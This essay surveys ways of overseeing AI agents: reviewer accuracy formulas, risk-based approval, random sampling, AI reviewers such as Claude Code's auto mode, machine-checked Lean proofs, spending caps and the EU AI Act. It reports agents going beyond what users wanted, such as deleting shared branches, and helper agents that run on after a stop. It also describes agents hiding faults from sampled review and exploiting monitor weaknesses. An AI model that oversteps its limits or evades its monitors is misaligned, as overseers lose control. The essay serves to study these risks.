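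Tests of AI oversight itself have been less encouraging than the shop game. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents and deception. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions the model was least confident about, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions.

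People could contribute more in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), where 416 participants judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was safe or a model was lying. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The groups and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would have been right 78% of the time.

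The researchers then showed people up to three possible answers from the model, with reasons. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model got about 347 wrong. Unaided groups answered 127 of those correctly, but groups with suggestions answered only 71 correctly. On the questions the model got right, groups with suggestions answered about 48 more correctly than unaided groups, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those gains don't help oversight, because they don't correct any of the model's errors.

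The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make use of the fact that people and models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for automatically choosing between the person's answer and the model's. On average, even the best rule for each setup did slightly worse than the better of the two sources alone.

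### When review is worth having

Suppose that an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its correct answers. Then:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

As a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they could mistakenly change. The table shows the results for a reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors.

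| Accuracy of the AI | Most that review can add | Share of correct answers spoiled that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 points | 12.9% |
| 90% | 3 points | 3.3% |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 0.3% |

Human review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer is better at the task than the system or has information it lacks, and regularly learns how past decisions turned out. Review lowers accuracy when a less accurate reviewer keeps changing a good system's answers, as with the hotel reviews. A bad system can also make a capable reviewer less accurate than they would have been without the AI, as happened with the last ten heart sounds.

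The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are. The maintainer who refused the harmful change could have rejected many useful changes and still done more good than harm. Review can therefore be worthwhile even with a very accurate system, if mistaken refusals are easy to reverse and the system's rare errors are hard to fix.

A reviewer who approves nearly everything barely changes accuracy, so review then mainly establishes who is responsible. Fuqua argues that this has value in regulated work, and some laws require it. But a programmer who stops only one in twenty dangerous commands is a poor safeguard, even if the records show that a person approved the other nineteen.

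## Ways to oversee work that people cannot check in full

When work arrives faster than reviewers can read it, they can keep up only by spending less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An organisation that can't give every item enough time can instead choose which items people read and protect itself against errors in the rest by other means.

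### Asking a person only about risky actions

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends matching human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while a person decides on actions that have large or irreversible effects, reach outside the organisation, or are unfamiliar.

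Two things then determine how much harm the person prevents:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that the rules send to a person × share of those that the person recognises

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Rules flag 9 of those 10 for a person to review, along with 50 harmless ones. If the person recognises 80% of the harmful actions they see, they stop about 7 of the 10 after reading only 59 actions. Someone who had to approve all 1,000, and noticed harmful ones at the same low rate as the paid testers of Claude Code, would stop one or two. The harmful action that the rules missed takes effect however careful the reviewer is.

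Sorting harmless commands from destructive ones is difficult because the same command can be either, depending on where it runs. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An agent can also mistake a database that colleagues rely on for a test copy.

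Users can weaken the rules too. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The Singapore Consensus would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. A good record is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. An agent that fails in 1% of its actions still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. Also, 300 correct expense claims are little evidence of how an agent would handle a payroll.

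### Checking a random sample

Suppose a reviewer checks a random 10% of actions and finds 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a single bad act is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If the same fault occurs n times, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ

| Times the fault occurs | Chance that someone catches it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 81% |
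| 50 | 98% |

Sampling works well for repeated faults but is a poor defence against rare disasters. A repeated fault occurs 12 or 13 times on average before anyone finds it. If the fault is that a shop overcharges customers by a dollar, the shop can refund them once it discovers the mistake. But if an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, there is a 92% chance that the sample misses it, and finding the deletion afterwards doesn't bring the data back.

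The table assumes that each check has an independent 80% chance of success. In practice, a reviewer may recognise some kinds of fault every time and others never. If they always miss one kind in five, the chance of catching a randomly chosen kind of fault can't rise above 80%, even if it occurs thousands of times. In that case, using reviewers with different expertise helps more than checking a larger sample.

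An organisation also has to find out its reviewers' success rate. Reid and colleagues suggest taking past cases, working out the right answers with plenty of time and resources, and comparing these with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to that work. Choosing the sample after the agent has finished makes this harder.

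### Review by another AI system

An AI reviewer can check every action and doesn't get tired. People still set its rules and deal with some of what it blocks, but they step in much less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which uses an AI reviewer, than under its previous default.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. Most other actions go to an AI reviewer. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't sway its decision. Its quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and its slower second stage reconsiders those actions. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

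Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let through more harmful actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

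In the later test, where the AI reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, the two missed many of the same commands. The AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only 6 of those (5%), so the commands that the AI missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A tired user's approval therefore added almost nothing to the AI review, though a specialist with time to investigate might have added more.

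Two AI reviewers can also miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing extra. Reid and colleagues point out that AI judges may make the same errors as the system they are judging, or agree with it too readily. A reviewer from another developer may help, but developers train their models on much of the same text.

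Training an agent to pass AI review can also teach it to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses, so Reid and colleagues recommend against using safety monitors' scores in training.

People also have to keep looking for new ways to deceive the reviewer. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode with simulated harmful actions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, which is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to known tricks. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so a miss rate measured on today's agents may not hold for later ones.

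Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People assigned to review AI output may use AI to do the reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Results that a computer can verify

In some mathematics, a computer can check every step without relying on another model's judgement. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first proved it in the 1990s, after a reviewer found a serious gap in an earlier version and the gap took about a year to repair.

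Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. Someone reading a line every two seconds for 40 hours a week would need about three and a half years to read it all. The proof checker Lean checked it instead, and two independent checking programs also examined it. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

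A person still has to check that the computer proved the right statement. If a typing error limited the theorem to numbers both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no such numbers exist. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

That check is harder when the statement is complicated. For example, the classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. To know that a computer has proved the usual theorem, people have to confirm that the definitions of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups are right.

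The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many small mistakes. Expert readers had missed or worked around these for decades, so software has a clear advantage over people in checking individual steps.

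Proof-checking software can also have faults. The security company Trail of Bits used a fault in Lean to make it accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For the same input, a function that extracts part of a text returned an empty text under its mathematical definition, but the whole text when the computer ran a faster, compiled version. Trail of Bits could therefore prove in Lean that an empty text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

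The false proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiled code was correct, not on a fault in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. This assumption appeared when the researchers asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. People therefore need to check the list of assumptions as well as the statement, but both are far shorter than the proof.

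Most work has no such checker because nobody can write down exactly what would make it correct. Reid and colleagues give the example of law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result.

Computers can check some work only in part. They can test a program in seconds, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A payroll program could pass every test and still underpay an employee whose contract began on 29 February. For a report, a computer can confirm that the totals add up and the cited documents exist, but a person still has to judge whether those documents support the conclusion.

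### Limiting the damage and undoing it

An organisation can also limit what happens if nobody notices an error in time. With a spending cap, the most it can lose is:

maximum loss = cap per agent per day × number of agents × days until someone checks

If each agent can spend at most $500 a day, 200 agents could still lose $300,000 over a three-day weekend, so the organisation also needs a cap on their total spending. Caps block legitimate purchases too, and someone has to decide when to raise them. A spending cap also does not stop an agent from leaking a confidential file.

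Delays give people time to intervene, and they make sampling much more useful. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in 50 payments, but none goes out until a reviewer has checked a random 10% of them. The reviewer then has about a 98% chance of finding the mistake before any money leaves. But if a task has ten steps and each must wait a day, it takes at least ten days.

Delays can also protect the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This keeps the queue from growing but gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

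In a trial run, the agent works on a copy of the data or with a few customers. People compare the results with what they wanted before letting it do more. Trials can miss problems that appear only at full scale or after a long time, especially when several agents respond to one another.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Programmers can often do this easily because their tools keep every previous version of the code. But if an agent has sent a contract or confidential data to another company, the organisation can't take it back without that company's cooperation or a court's help. Even when rollback is possible, people have to know what to undo. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made the firm's losses worse by removing the code that worked.

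Stopping an agent can also be difficult because any agents it has started to help it may continue after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal on to these helpers and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as some AI built into products such as medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

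As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

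The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a company could comply with a human on the loop for some uses. But if a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

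These rules do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply many of them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines they need to meet the requirements, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

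### Whether a person must still decide

One reason to have a person make a decision is that the person can answer for it. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for its actions. Someone refused a job or a loan can ask a human decision-maker for reasons and challenge them. A person who expects such questions also has a motive to look carefully. On this view, keeping a human decision-maker can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the results more accurate.

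However, an approval can look like a decision when nobody has really made one. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. It may even increase the danger if managers remove other safeguards because they believe someone is checking. It is also unfair to the reviewer, who may be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of finding.

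Workplace incentives can add to the problem. McClune argues that organisations tend to penalise the person the AI Act expects to override the system. This is her opinion, and she does not measure how often it happens, but a reviewer with a daily quota has a reason not to stop and investigate.

The two positions conflict less if no one has to be responsible for each action separately. A manager can answer for the spending caps, the rules about which actions need approval and the share of work that people sample, because one person can understand and change all of these. Reviewers can then spend their time on the decisions that remain. This works well for thousands of small purchases, but less well for the loan applicant, who may want to know that someone considered their case. A manager who chose a sensible sampling rate can't give them that assurance.
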